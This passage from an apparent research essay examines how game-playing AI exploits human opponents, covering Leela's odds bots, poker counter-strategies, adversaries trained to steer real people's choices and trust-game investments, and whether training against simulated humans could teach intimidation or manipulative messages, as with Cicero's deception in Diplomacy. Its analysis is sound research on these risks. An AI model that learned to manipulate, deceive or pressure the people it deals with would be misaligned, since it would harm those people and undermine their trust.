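All this could work without any information specific to people. Kaufman argues that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The contempt bot was already playing at grandmaster level at knight odds, and contempt contains no data about people. When the developers adjusted contempt for larger handicaps, the best settings barely changed. They concluded that the main aims were to get a reasonable opening and avoid forced exchanges, whatever the handicap.

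According to Kaufman, the networks trained against human-like opponents were much stronger than Leela with contempt. But the training both introduced an opponent that imitates people and gave the network hundreds of thousands of games from starting positions that were rare or absent in its earlier training. The extra games would improve its play against any opponent, because it would stop evaluating positions as if missing bishops were still on the board.

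To separate the two effects, someone would have to train two copies of Leela on the same handicaps, one against a human-like network and the other against an ordinary engine weakened to the same rating, and test both against people. If the two copies did equally well, the human-like opponent would have mattered only because it was weak. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's results give some reason to expect a difference, since engines with limited search make different mistakes from people.

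Kaufman says that in his own testing, the odds bots do far better than normal engines when they give odds to bots trained on human games. He says their advantage is probably smaller, though still clear, when they give odds to traditional engines. He gives no figures, but if he is right, some of their skill is specific to human-like play and some of it is general.

He also finds little difference between giving odds to a person rated 2500 and giving the same odds to a human-imitating bot that would score evenly with that person in ordinary chess. This is the best evidence that what Leela learns from simulated people works on real ones. Such transfer isn't guaranteed, since in Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues' agent had a smaller advantage with real people than with a simulated one. Leela's developers rely on the similarity because they choose new networks and search settings mainly by testing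 them against human-like bots. When they gave the queen-odds bot a larger network in December 2025, it gained about 50 rating points against bots, and early results against people suggested a similar or larger gain.

However, equal scores don't show that Leela beats people and the bot in the same way. A person rated 2500 might lose to tactics in time trouble and the bot to slow positional pressure, and the scores could still match. They would also match if Leela were exploiting general weakness in both, since the comparison pairs opponents of equal strength.

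The odds networks contain an opponent model in the broad sense, because part of their training was to predict the moves of the human-like side, and the search uses those predictions. The model is second-hand, since Leela learned from networks that had learned from people. It is still unclear how much of the bots' success depends on modeling people in particular rather than just a weaker player.

### One opponent for everyone

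The training opponent is a blend of many players. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing against Maia 1100 to facing a committee of players with that rating, whose personal quirks tend to average out. A network trained against this blend learns the mistakes those players have in common. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that a bot could do better by analysing a player's earlier games to predict that player's mistakes, which the present bots don't do.

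In the Jerusalem match, Leela's performance rating was 2417 against the nine titled players, compared with 2321 overall. The Leela Chess Zero project explains that the program evaluates positions as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds. If the opening goes badly, it therefore accepts a draw by repetition, even against someone it would probably have beaten. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on. A bot that had detected its opponent's weakness would have avoided the repetition.

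### More time and more practice

The bots' results also fall when people have longer to think. At rook odds in blitz, mostly at three minutes plus two seconds, Leela scored 39 wins, 11 draws and nine losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50. That is a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points above its rating in the slower games in Jerusalem. People generally play about 500 points better at the slower speed, so the handicap seems to widen the gap between the two speeds, though the two groups of players were different.

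Kaufman, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, estimates that Nakamura, who lost heavily at knight odds with three minutes plus two seconds a move, would have had an even contest with ten minutes plus five seconds. In a classical match in January 2025, grandmaster Joel Benjamin led the knight-odds bot 4–3 with one game left, which guaranteed him at least a tie, according to a post quoted in Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

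Some players suspect that the bots save difficult moves for their opponents' final seconds. A regular opponent of the queen-odds bot writes in Kaufman's thread that it has an uncanny ability to play a burst of fast moves that need accurate calculation just as his time runs out. But the LessWrong commenter who describes the training believes that Maia doesn't know the time control. If so, a network trained against it couldn't have learned that people panic when the clock runs low. A simpler explanation is that the bot plays fast, difficult moves throughout the game, and people find them hardest to answer with only seconds left.

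People also get better at beating the bots. Xiong had a losing record on his first day of the challenge, and said his many earlier one-minute games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. A commenter on the LessWrong post with a blitz rating of about 2470 lost his first few games at queen odds but had passed 50% after about 70 games at five minutes plus three seconds. The regular opponent who complained about the clock says he now falls for far fewer stalemate tricks.

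Some of this improvement is specific to the bots. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a Lichess blogger describes beating the knight-odds bot with an opening line about 250 years old. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Kaufman (2024) worried that repeated openings would turn games into a memory test and planned to change the opening book to prevent this.

Pablo Restrepo, a player rated 2082, drew three blitz games in a row against Leela at rook odds with almost no attacking, and posted them in Kaufman's thread on the Nakamura match. He locked the pawns and then, in the two longer games, mostly moved his king back and forth between two squares while Leela manoeuvred behind its own pawns. One game lasted 125 moves. Human-like networks learn from people who usually try to win when they are a rook ahead, so Leela had probably faced few opponents in training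 that kept the position closed and waited.

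## Exploiting a person through an imperfect model

Any program tuned to a model of its opponents may face a player who doesn't fit the model, as Leela did when its opponent locked the pawns and waited. How much the program can lose depends on how far it has moved from equilibrium play to exploit the model.

### Why a best response can lose badly

In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained two agents to play 15-minute matches with simulated robot arms. One trained only against a baseline program supplied by the organisers of a robot competition. The other used the same algorithm but faced a changing pool of up to 25 opponents. The pool initially contained the baseline program and earlier agents with balanced, aggressive and defensive styles. Frozen copies of the agent itself gradually replaced these opponents during training.

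| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-only agent against the baseline | 14.5–0.1 |
| Self-play agent against the baseline | 6.1–0.2 |
| Baseline-only agent against the self-play agent | 0.7–14.3 |

The agent that beat the baseline by more was therefore much weaker than the other agent against an unfamiliar opponent. Both agents did much of their learning from imagined continuations of play. Orsula had hoped that the randomness in these would prepare an agent for new opponents, but the last result convinced him that it doesn't.

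The same thing happens when a program calculates a best response instead of finding one by trial and error. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, modelled seven programs that play two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They typically watched a program play 5 million hands, counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which always folding loses 750. The response to a program called A80 won 1,048 from A80 but lost between 231 and 557 to each of the other seven opponents.

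A best response takes the maximum risk however small the advantage it is based on. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is the best response both to someone who throws rock 50% of the time and the other two 25% each, and to someone who throws rock 34% of the time and the other two 33% each. The expected gain is 0.25 a round against the first player and only 0.01 against the second, but in both cases always playing paper can lose 1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors.

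### Restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise called a restricted Nash response. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever hurts the program most. The program then chooses the strategy that maximises

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*W*

where *G* is the strategy's average result against the model and *W* is its average result against the opponent best suited to beat it. With *p* = 0 this gives equilibrium play, and with *p* = 1 it gives a best response.

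The earlier player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Against this player, rock averages 0 a round and paper averages 1/4, so a program that plays rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 averages 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. The program's worst opponent throws scissors every time, winning two rounds in three and losing the third on average, so the program loses an average of 1/3 a round.

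| Strategy | *G* | *W* | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 | below 2/3 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | −1/3 | between 2/3 and 8/9 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | −1 | above 8/9 |

The mixture does better than equilibrium play when *p*/6 exceeds (1 − *p*)/3, which means *p* must be above 2/3. Always playing paper gains another 1/12 against the model but risks another 2/3, so it beats the mixture only when *p*/12 exceeds 2(1 − *p*)/3, which means *p* must be above 8/9.

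A program could also choose at random each round between equilibrium play and paper. To keep the risk at 1/3 a round, it would have to choose paper over equilibrium play one time in three, for an average gain of 1/12. The restricted response gains twice as much for the same risk. It never plays scissors, which loses to the player's favourite throw, and it sometimes plays rock, which beats the scissors that would beat paper.

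Johanson and colleagues prove that, in general, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model. If one did, it would have a higher *G* and a *W* at least as good, so the maximisation would have produced it instead. But the theorem covers only results against the model, and a real opponent may play differently.

In poker, the researchers set *p* for each opponent so that the response could lose at most about 100 on the same scale. The averages below cover all eight opponents, including the one modelled.

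| Program modelled | Best response, against it | Best response, average | Restricted response, against it | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

A near-equilibrium program averaged 56 against the same opponents. The restricted responses therefore did about as well overall, while winning much more from the programs they were meant to exploit. The researchers also built players that switched among four responses during a match, depending on which was winning. Against two programs that nobody had modelled, the player with restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, and the player with best responses did poorly.

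### Trusting the model where there are observations

Using a single *p* assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) used limited observations to model Orange, an overly aggressive poker program with only small weaknesses. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the response easier to exploit and less profitable against Orange. Even with a million games, responses with high values of *p* won more against the model but less against Orange itself.

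Orange's opponent in the games mattered too. A million games of Orange against itself were useless for a restricted Nash response. Orange never enters some situations by choice, so the model's predictions for them were guesses. The useful data came from games against Probe, a program that never folds and picks at random between calling and raising, which led Orange into many more situations.

Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data-biased response, uses a separate *p* for each situation. In one version,

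*p* = *P*ₘₐₓ × min(*n*/10, 1)

where *n* is the number of times the opponent has acted in that situation and *P*ₘₐₓ is the most the program will ever trust the model. Suppose *P*ₘₐₓ is 0.8 and the player in rock-paper-scissors seems to favour rock both after a loss and after three ties in a row. The program has seen 40 throws after losses, so *p* is 0.8 there and it plays rock 1/3 and paper 2/3. It has seen only two throws after three ties, so *p* is 0.16 and it stays at equilibrium. Where it has seen nothing, it assumes the worst opponent.

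With only 100 or 1,000 observed games of Orange, this method gained very little, but it became only slightly more exploitable as long as *P*ₘₐₓ was below 1. It could make some use of games Orange played against itself, though Probe's games still worked better. A version that trusted the model fully after one observation still overfitted, while a version that ignored the model until it had ten observations, then trusted it fully, did not.

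Records of human games resemble Orange's games against itself in that they contain only situations the players chose to enter. An imitation network trained on these records makes the gaps harder to see, because it gives every legal move a probability in every position without showing how many games support that probability. A program that trains against the network therefore can't distinguish a well-supported human habit from a poorly supported prediction, and reinforcement learning will exploit both.

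Keeping a range of possible models doesn't solve this by itself. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) point out that a single estimate of an opponent's strategy is almost certainly wrong, and they prefer a probability distribution over strategies. But Johanson and Bowling note that if only one round remains, the best reply to a distribution is the best reply to its average. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be the rock-heavy player or someone who throws scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. The average is 37.5% rock, 25% paper and 37.5% scissors, so the best reply is always rock, which can again lose every round.

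Programs that search can also limit how much they rely on the opponent model. Hernandez and colleagues use the model to choose which replies the search examines first, and the search can then move on to stronger ones. They rejected letting the model dictate the replies because the resulting play would be very brittle if the model was wrong. Leela's search-contempt does the opposite and freezes the replies.

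### Exploiting without risking the game's value

A restricted response can still lose more than equilibrium play would. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines a stricter standard, safe exploitation, as profiting from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the game's value on average. *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) developed this idea for repeated games, where a program can risk an amount that depends on the history of the match.

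The allowance has to come from mistakes that lower the opponent's average score even against equilibrium play. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no such mistakes, because every throw averages 0 against equilibrium play. If the program ever departs from equilibrium, an opponent who anticipates this can win that round on average and play at equilibrium from then on, so the program loses its guarantee. Earlier wins don't make up for this, because they were luck and a losing streak was equally likely.

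If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth throw that lost to the other three, an opponent who played it once would give the program 1 point more than it could guarantee itself. The program could then risk that point by playing paper once on a guess about the opponent's next throw, because losing that round would only bring its total back to 0.

Go and chess are full of such mistakes. In an odds game, the player giving odds may have no theoretical win or draw to protect. Leela's position without a queen is presumably lost against perfect play, and if so, no trap can lower the game's value. A wrong model of the human player then hurts Leela only in games that a better-chosen trap would have won.

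Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, describe a method that allows a small fixed risk per hand. The program acts on an opponent's habit only when a confidence interval shows that the habit differs from equilibrium play by more than 10 percentage points. It then assumes the mildest version of the habit that the interval allows. If the interval for rock ran from 45% to 55%, for example, the model would use 45%. The program computes restricted responses for several values of *p*, calculates the most each could lose, and plays only those within its limit.

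In Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, this method earned 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for strong evidence and then exploits fully. Its strategies could lose at most 0.15 chips a hand on average, compared with 2.04 for a coin-toss mixture based on the same model. A wrong model can reduce the winnings, but the limit on losses still holds, even if the opponent knows the program's strategy and adapts to it, because the worst-case calculation doesn't use the model.

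That calculation covers every possible continuation of the game, so it can't be done for Go or chess. Even in a somewhat larger version of Leduc, the program often gathered too little evidence in a short match to exploit anything. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) observes that earlier methods for larger games relied on searches that stop early and can't include the opponent model beyond that point.

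### An adversary trained on simulated people

All these opponents were programs. The most direct evidence about people comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, who trained programs to steer people's choices in three simple tasks:

1. They trained a small recurrent network to predict what people would do next from their earlier choices and what followed.
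2. They froze this network's weights and used reinforcement learning to train another program, the adversary, to steer the simulated person towards a chosen goal.
3. They tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

| Task | People in the training data | New participants | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target | 50% for equal choice |
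| Pressing a key or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors | 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game, maximum earnings | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more | Random repayments |
| Trust game, fair outcome | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap in earnings | Random repayments |

All four differences were statistically significant.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square and saw whether their choice won a small reward. The adversary aimed to make them prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. Before every choice, it decided which squares would carry a reward. In simulations, it got around the restriction by rewarding the target early on and then, once the simulated person kept choosing the target, assigning rewards to the other square when they would go unseen. If the simulated person tended to return to the target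 after an unrewarded try at the other square, the adversary put a reward on the other square right after that try.

This adversary used an opponent model in a strong sense. As a participant played, the recurrent network updated its internal state with that person's choices and rewards, and the adversary received this state as input. Two people on the same turn could therefore get different rewards if they had made different choices earlier.

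In the second task, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the 350 symbols. It placed more of the rare ones towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out because a cluster would have kept people alert. Dezfouli and colleagues gave it no information about the participant's responses, so it relied on what it had learned about people in general. Its ordering still raised errors by about 23%. The study excluded participants with 32 or more errors, both when fitting the network and when testing the adversary.

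In each of the trust game's ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then sharply reduced its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75%. For example, if a person invests 4 units, the adversary receives 12 and returns 9. It keeps only 3, but if the person then invests 16, it receives 48.

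The same method can serve a benign goal. Another adversary was trained to equalize both players' total earnings. It also began by building trust when investments were low, because small investments leave no way to even out the earnings.

### What carried over to real people

The adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation. In the first task, the adversary got the simulated person to choose the target 76.4% of the time and real people 70%, so its advantage over an even split was about three quarters as large with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from those in the training data.

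They also trained an adversary against an artificial learner that follows a standard reinforcement-learning rule. It got that learner to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network fitted to people to do so only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people reached only 55.2% with a network fitted to the artificial learner. Using the wrong model removed most of the advantage but did no greater damage, because the participants in this task couldn't exploit the adversary's mistakes, as an opponent in poker or air hockey could.

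The method's main danger is that the adversary may lead the simulated person into situations the original data doesn't cover. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks very small, with three to ten units for the human data, to reduce wild predictions in such situations. Their trust-game data also helped, because it came from people whose partner chose repayments at random. It therefore showed how people react to both generosity and meanness, much as Probe's play revealed how Orange behaves in unusual situations.

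Two later studies extend this work, but neither repeats it with people on the same tasks. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) uses the two-choice and trust tasks to look for weaknesses in language models' decisions. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of human play to help chess players. Its program recommends the move with the best expected result if the person plays the rest of the game at their usual level, rather than the move that would be best if followed by perfect play.

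The researchers fitted the model to 256 million positions from Lichess and tested it with 20 players in 600 games. Its advice significantly improved the results of weak and average players, and helped strong players about as much as Stockfish's advice did. A program trying to exploit a person would need the same estimate of how that person will handle a position, but would use it to choose the positions they handle worst. The results suggest that such estimates hold for real players, although these players had no reason to resist the program.

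### When people notice and adapt

The LessWrong commenter thought that AlphaGo would learn intimidation especially well from a simulated human who didn't learn from its play. The rock-paper-scissors example shows what changes when the opponent does learn. Suppose the rock-heavy player eventually discovers the program's strategy and starts to beat it, and the program needs five rounds to notice and return to equilibrium play. Its total expected winnings depend on how long the player kept the old habit:

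| Rounds before the player adapts | Always paper | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | +1.7 |
| 40 | +5 | +5 |
| 100 | +20 | +15 |

The thresholds here are the same as those from the restricted Nash response. The mixture breaks even when the player keeps the habit for 10 of 15 rounds, or 2/3. Always playing paper does as well as the mixture when the habit lasts 40 of 45 rounds, or 8/9. So *p* can also stand for the share of the match in which the habit lasts. Training against a simulated human who never adapts amounts to setting *p* to 1, and it produces the strategy that loses most when a real person adapts.

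In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, Sundvall and Dyson (2022) had people play rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. When an opponent had an exploitable pattern, people learned to exploit it, even if this meant going against the usual tendency to repeat a winning throw and change a losing one. Against opponents with no such pattern, people's play became close to random, which leaves a program little to exploit.

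An opponent can also fake a habit. Throwing rock too often loses nothing on average while the program plays at equilibrium and collects evidence. Once the program switches to paper, the opponent can switch to scissors. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) therefore treats deceptive opponents and honest errors in the model as separate problems. The poker article *Want to Win in Theory, or in Real Life?* recommends exploiting weaker players ruthlessly and playing more defensively against stronger ones, because a good player who notices an adjustment can take advantage of it.

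Learning doesn't always protect people, though. The simulated people in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments had fixed weights, but their behaviour still changed with experience. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had developed this kind of network to imitate how people learn from the results of their choices. In the two-square task, the adversary uses that learning. Someone who ignored the rewards and chose at random would pick the target 50% of the time whatever the adversary did.

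The trust game shows both effects. Someone who invested 10 units every round, regardless of the repayments, would let the adversary keep 300 units over ten rounds and get nothing back. Someone who reacts to repayments forces the adversary to return part of the money, but the adversary can also use a few generous rounds to draw out larger investments. A person who learns which choices have paid off can therefore be easier to steer than the commenter's static human, while one who learns what the program is doing is harder to exploit.

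The network's training data contains plenty of the first kind of learning and little of the second, because nobody was trying to manipulate the people who supplied the data. To fill such gaps when an adversary fails, Dezfouli and colleagues suggest retraining the simulated person on data from people who faced that adversary, training a new adversary, and repeating the process. Each round would add data on how people respond to being steered.

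This wouldn't necessarily stop the program from exploiting people, because training would favour exploitation they fail to notice. The two-square task already gives an example. Participants saw only the result of the square they chose, not the rewards they missed on the other, so even an alert person had little evidence that anything was wrong.

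## Whether training against simulated people would produce intimidation

Self-play can teach a program to bluff but not to intimidate. Either can make an opponent give up a game they might have won, but a bluff can work on a player who reasons perfectly, while intimidation requires one who reacts to fear against their own interest.

### Bluffing in a three-card game

Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to show the difference exactly. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either bets one more chip or checks (declines to bet). After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses the pot. After a check, the second player either checks too or bets, and the first player responds to a bet by calling or folding. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

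The game has many equilibria, which *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) indexes by a number α between 0 and 1/3. The first player bets the jack with probability α and the king with probability 3α, and never bets the queen. A bet with the jack is a bluff, since the jack loses to both other cards.

Suppose the first player has the jack. Checking loses 1 chip, because the jack loses if both players check and should fold if the opponent bets. Betting loses 2 against the king, which always calls. If the queen calls with probability *c*, the average result of betting is

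½(−2) + ½[−2*c* + (1 − *c*)] = −½ − 3*c*/2

This equals −1, the result of checking, when *c* = 1/3. If the queen calls less often, bluffing pays.

The one-to-three ratio makes calling and folding equally good for a player who has the queen and faces a bet. Folding loses 1. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. If the first player bets the jack with probability α and the king with probability β, calling averages 2(α − β)/(α + β), which equals −1, the same as folding, when β = 3α. Since β can't exceed 1, α can't exceed 1/3.

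A program can find this by playing itself. Suppose its copies bet only with the king. A copy with the queen then learns to fold to every bet, so *c* = 0 and a bet with the jack averages −½ instead of −1. Training rewards that bet, so the program starts to bluff. Once it bets the jack more than a third as often as the king, calling with the queen becomes better than folding, and the extra calls make bluffing less attractive. This process uses no human data and doesn't require any copy to feel fear.

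*On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) describes a standard way to do this calculation in a similar game. Two simulated players play many rounds, and each keeps a running total of how much better each alternative action would have done, called its regret. Each player then favours the actions with the most regret. The strategies can swing back and forth, but averaged over the rounds they approach equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that fictitious play, another form of self-play, stopped improving in a test on Kuhn poker while its strategy was still exploitable.

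Libratus and Pluribus are much larger examples. Libratus beat top professionals at two-player poker, and Pluribus played against several opponents at once. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) credits Pluribus with out-bluffing the best human players, and explains that superhuman poker programs learned by playing millions of games against copies of themselves. According to Murgoci and colleagues, programs of this kind treat every hand as a separate encounter. They therefore bluff a nervous player as often as a calm one.

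### Folding the best card

At equilibrium, calling with the queen does no better on average than folding it, so a player who folds it to a bluff hasn't made a mistake. The king can't lose, so folding it is always a mistake, and a player who does so because a bet looks frightening is like a Go player who resigns an even game out of fear.

Self-play soon eliminates such folds, since a copy that folds the king loses chips for nothing. Other training opponents can keep making them. Murgoci and colleagues include a program called Folder that folds every card, a Nit that continues only with the king and a Calling Station that rarely folds. The formula above gives the value of betting the jack against each:

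| Second player | Calls with the queen | Calls with the king | Betting the jack | Checking the jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder | never | never | +1 | −1 |
| Nit | never | always | −0.5 | −1 |
| Equilibrium play | one time in three | always | −1 | −1 |
| Calling Station | always | always | −2 | −1 |

A program trained only against Folder would learn to bet every hand. This would be a learned response, like the paper-only program's, and the program would learn it whether Folder's designers meant to represent terror, boredom or a programming error.

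When opponents vary, a program gains by learning which ones fold. Murgoci and colleagues trained AlphaExploitem against a mix of hand-written players and past versions of itself, giving it a record of every earlier hand against its current opponent. In Kuhn poker it won 0.38 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a standard betting unit) from the hand-written opponents, but only 0.09 when the researchers hid the earlier hands. In Leduc hold'em the figures were 1.10 and 0.54, and it did about as well against hand-written opponents that were not used in training. AlphaExploitem evidently uses what it infers about its opponent, though none of these opponents was a person or an imitation of one.

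In Go and chess both players see the whole position, so a program can't misrepresent it. It can only play moves that the opponent misjudges or is too intimidated to answer well. The frightening attack in the earlier example was worth 0.65 against people and 0.50 in self-play, and bluffing can't account for that difference.

### Four conditions

A program that trains against a simulated human could learn to intimidate real people if four conditions hold:

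1. Its actions reach the person, and the simulated human receives the same signals.
2. The simulated human reacts to those signals as a frightened person would.
3. The reward counts the result of that reaction, such as a resignation, as a win.
4. Training tries the behaviour often enough to discover that it pays.

Go meets the first part of the first condition because the person sees every stone. Whether it meets the second part depends on the simulation's input. If instant replies unsettle people, a program can learn to use them only by training against a simulated human that receives the timing of the program's moves. Maia-3 receives positions and ratings, so it can't react to the speed of a reply.

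The simulated human's reaction is the hardest requirement to meet. The models in Hanna's Amadeus can't resign, so they can't simulate a person being intimidated into resigning. Allie can resign, and Zhang and colleagues found that it did so in 86.4% of the positions where people resigned and in only 0.1% of those where they played on. But their rule lets Allie resign only if resignation is more probable than every legal move and its predicted result is below −0.9 (on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win), which is an expected score of less than 5%.

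This rule would hide the reaction the LessWrong commenter has in mind. In the frightening-attack example, the defender's expected score against the attack is 0.35, which is −0.3 on Allie's scale. Even if Allie had learned that 30% of people resign there, the rule would keep it playing, so the attack would never succeed through fear during training. To reproduce the reaction, a designer would have to remove the threshold and let the simulated player resign 30% of the time in that position.

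It is also unclear whether Allie has learned any such thing. Zhang and colleagues describe resignation as conceding a lost game out of respect for the opponent, and most resignations in their data are presumably of this kind. When someone resigns a level game, we can't tell from the record whether the attack frightened them or they quit for an unrelated reason. None of the move-predicting networks discussed so far is known to represent fear.

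The reward is easier to arrange, since a resignation already counts as a win. But training games would have to end when the simulated human decides to give up, rather than when the estimated value falls below a threshold, as in AlphaZero. If the designer ignored resignations and played every game to its natural end, the system would gain from frightening its opponent only when the fear caused bad moves.

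### Finding a threat by trial and error

The earlier estimate of how rarely self-play would spell out a threat assumed only ten stones. Suppose a fuller message takes 30, and that the program, each time it moves, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of playing the next stone the message needs. The probability of completing the message in one game is

(1/1000)³⁰ = 10⁻⁹⁰

Even the most accurate simulation of a frightened person wouldn't help, because the simulated person would never read the threat.

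The program would need to be rewarded for partial messages. If each stone raised the opponent's chance of resigning enough for training to reinforce the move, the program could learn the message one stone at a time. It would try the first stone about once in 1,000 games, learn to play it regularly, and then discover the second. Learning all 30 stones this way might take tens of thousands of attempts instead of 10⁹⁰.

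However, each stone would have to make up for a wasted turn. If wasting a turn cuts the chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.50, more than one opponent in ten would have to resign after seeing a single stone that does not yet convey a message. Small benefits also take many games to detect. Distinguishing a win rate of 56% from one of 55% by two standard errors takes about 10,000 trials, since the standard error is then 0.5/√10,000 = 0.005. At one trial per 1,000 games, that is 10 million games for one stone, about twice as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run.

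### The case for cruder pressure

The commenter's prediction is much more plausible for pressure applied through moves alone. A program can keep the position complicated by avoiding trades, and give its opponent a new problem every turn until the opponent makes a mistake or gives up.

Prolonging the game in this way arguably meets every condition. The person can't avoid the extra moves. A network can learn from human records how people play late in a long game and, if it receives the clock, as Otter does, how they play when short of time. The program gets credit for a win whether the person loses through a blunder, runs out of time or resigns from weariness. Training can find the behaviour easily because it consists of ordinary moves that each slightly raise the chance of winning, so a program that wins more often after declining one exchange will learn to decline others.

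Suppose a program has a lost position and can either simplify, which leaves a 10% chance of winning, or keep the game complicated for 20 more moves and win if the person blunders. If people blunder on 1% of moves, the chance of at least one blunder is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

A player who blunders on 3% of moves when short of time has a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of blundering at least once in 20 moves. Because longer games give the opponent more chances to blunder, training against a simulated human would reward the program for prolonging the game even if the simulation ignored the clock. The reward would be stronger if the simulated human could get into time trouble. Leela's odds bots behave much like this when they avoid exchanges.

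Present simulations probably understate the benefit of intimidating an opponent. Allie's predictions of how long a person will think about each move correlate well with the actual times (0.70, where 1 is perfect), but they tend to be too short. If a designer subtracted the predicted times from a simulated clock, the simulated player would run short of time later than a real one. Zhang and colleagues also excluded moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock from their test, so Allie's accuracy in time trouble is unknown.

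The main objection is that exploiting tiredness or time pressure isn't intimidation. A tired player who blunders hasn't given in to a threat, and a player with ten seconds left is in real difficulty. The example works even if the simulated human has no emotions and only makes occasional mistakes. A closer case would be a player who resigns a good position because they can't bear to play on. A program could learn to cause that by the same small steps, but only if the simulated human also resigned good positions.

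| | Threat written in stones | Frightening attack | Prolonging the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach the person? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would a simulated human react? | No, the records contain no examples | Perhaps, if people's resignations or errors show it | Yes, through errors |
| Does the reaction count as a win? | If the simulated human can resign | If it can resign, or plays badly | Yes |
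| Can training find it? | Practically never | Yes, it can take a single move | Yes, one move at a time |

The commenter is therefore probably wrong about written threats and right about pressure in a loose sense. The prediction about attacks that frighten people into resigning depends on simulated players reacting that way, which nobody has shown they do.

If a program did learn intimidating behaviour, some of it would probably work on real people. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries worked on real people, but they exploited reactions that were in the training data.

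### Cicero: a player that can talk

Systems that use language can communicate much more, and finding a threat is no longer a problem. If a language model writes a threatening message just once in 1,000 games, five million games will contain about 5,000 of them, which is plenty to compare with other messages during training.

Cicero, Meta's program for the version of Diplomacy with conversation, shows what such a system can learn from records of people. Its designers took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that had learned from internet text, and trained it further on more than 40,000 human games. They also had software label the messages in those games with the moves that the players were planning, so that the model learned to write messages that fit a given plan. On each turn, Cicero works in four steps:

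1. It predicts what every player will do, from the board and the conversation so far.
2. It refines these predictions with the anchored search, piKL, and chooses planned moves for itself and the player it is writing to.
3. It writes several possible messages that fit the plan.
4. It filters out messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would harm its position.

The search is needed partly because a pure imitation of human players is easy to manipulate. In Meta's example, a rival tells such a model they are glad it has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. People in the training data wrote such messages only after a real agreement, so the model may move the unit even though it never agreed to do so and the move is a blunder. A program that trained against this imitation could easily discover the trick. The result would look like skilful manipulation but would probably fail against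 a person who remembers the conversation.

According to Meta's *AI Gameplay*, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people in 2022 and sent an average of 130 messages a game. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

The same page lists "Using honesty as a tactic" among Cicero's strengths, but the Washington Post called the model "adept at negotiation and trickery". *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) quotes the Post's description and sets out to test it. The researchers ran two dozen games between people and Cicero, totalling more than 200 hours of human play. Players recorded their planned moves before any conversation and marked messages they thought were lies. The researchers used a language parser to extract promises and proposals, then compared them with the moves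 players actually made. They counted a message as persuasive if the recipient dropped an earlier plan and made the proposed move.

Cicero won nearly every game, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. Players could also reliably tell which of their rivals was Cicero, so it may have been less persuasive partly because they distrusted a machine, and not just because of the quality of its arguments.

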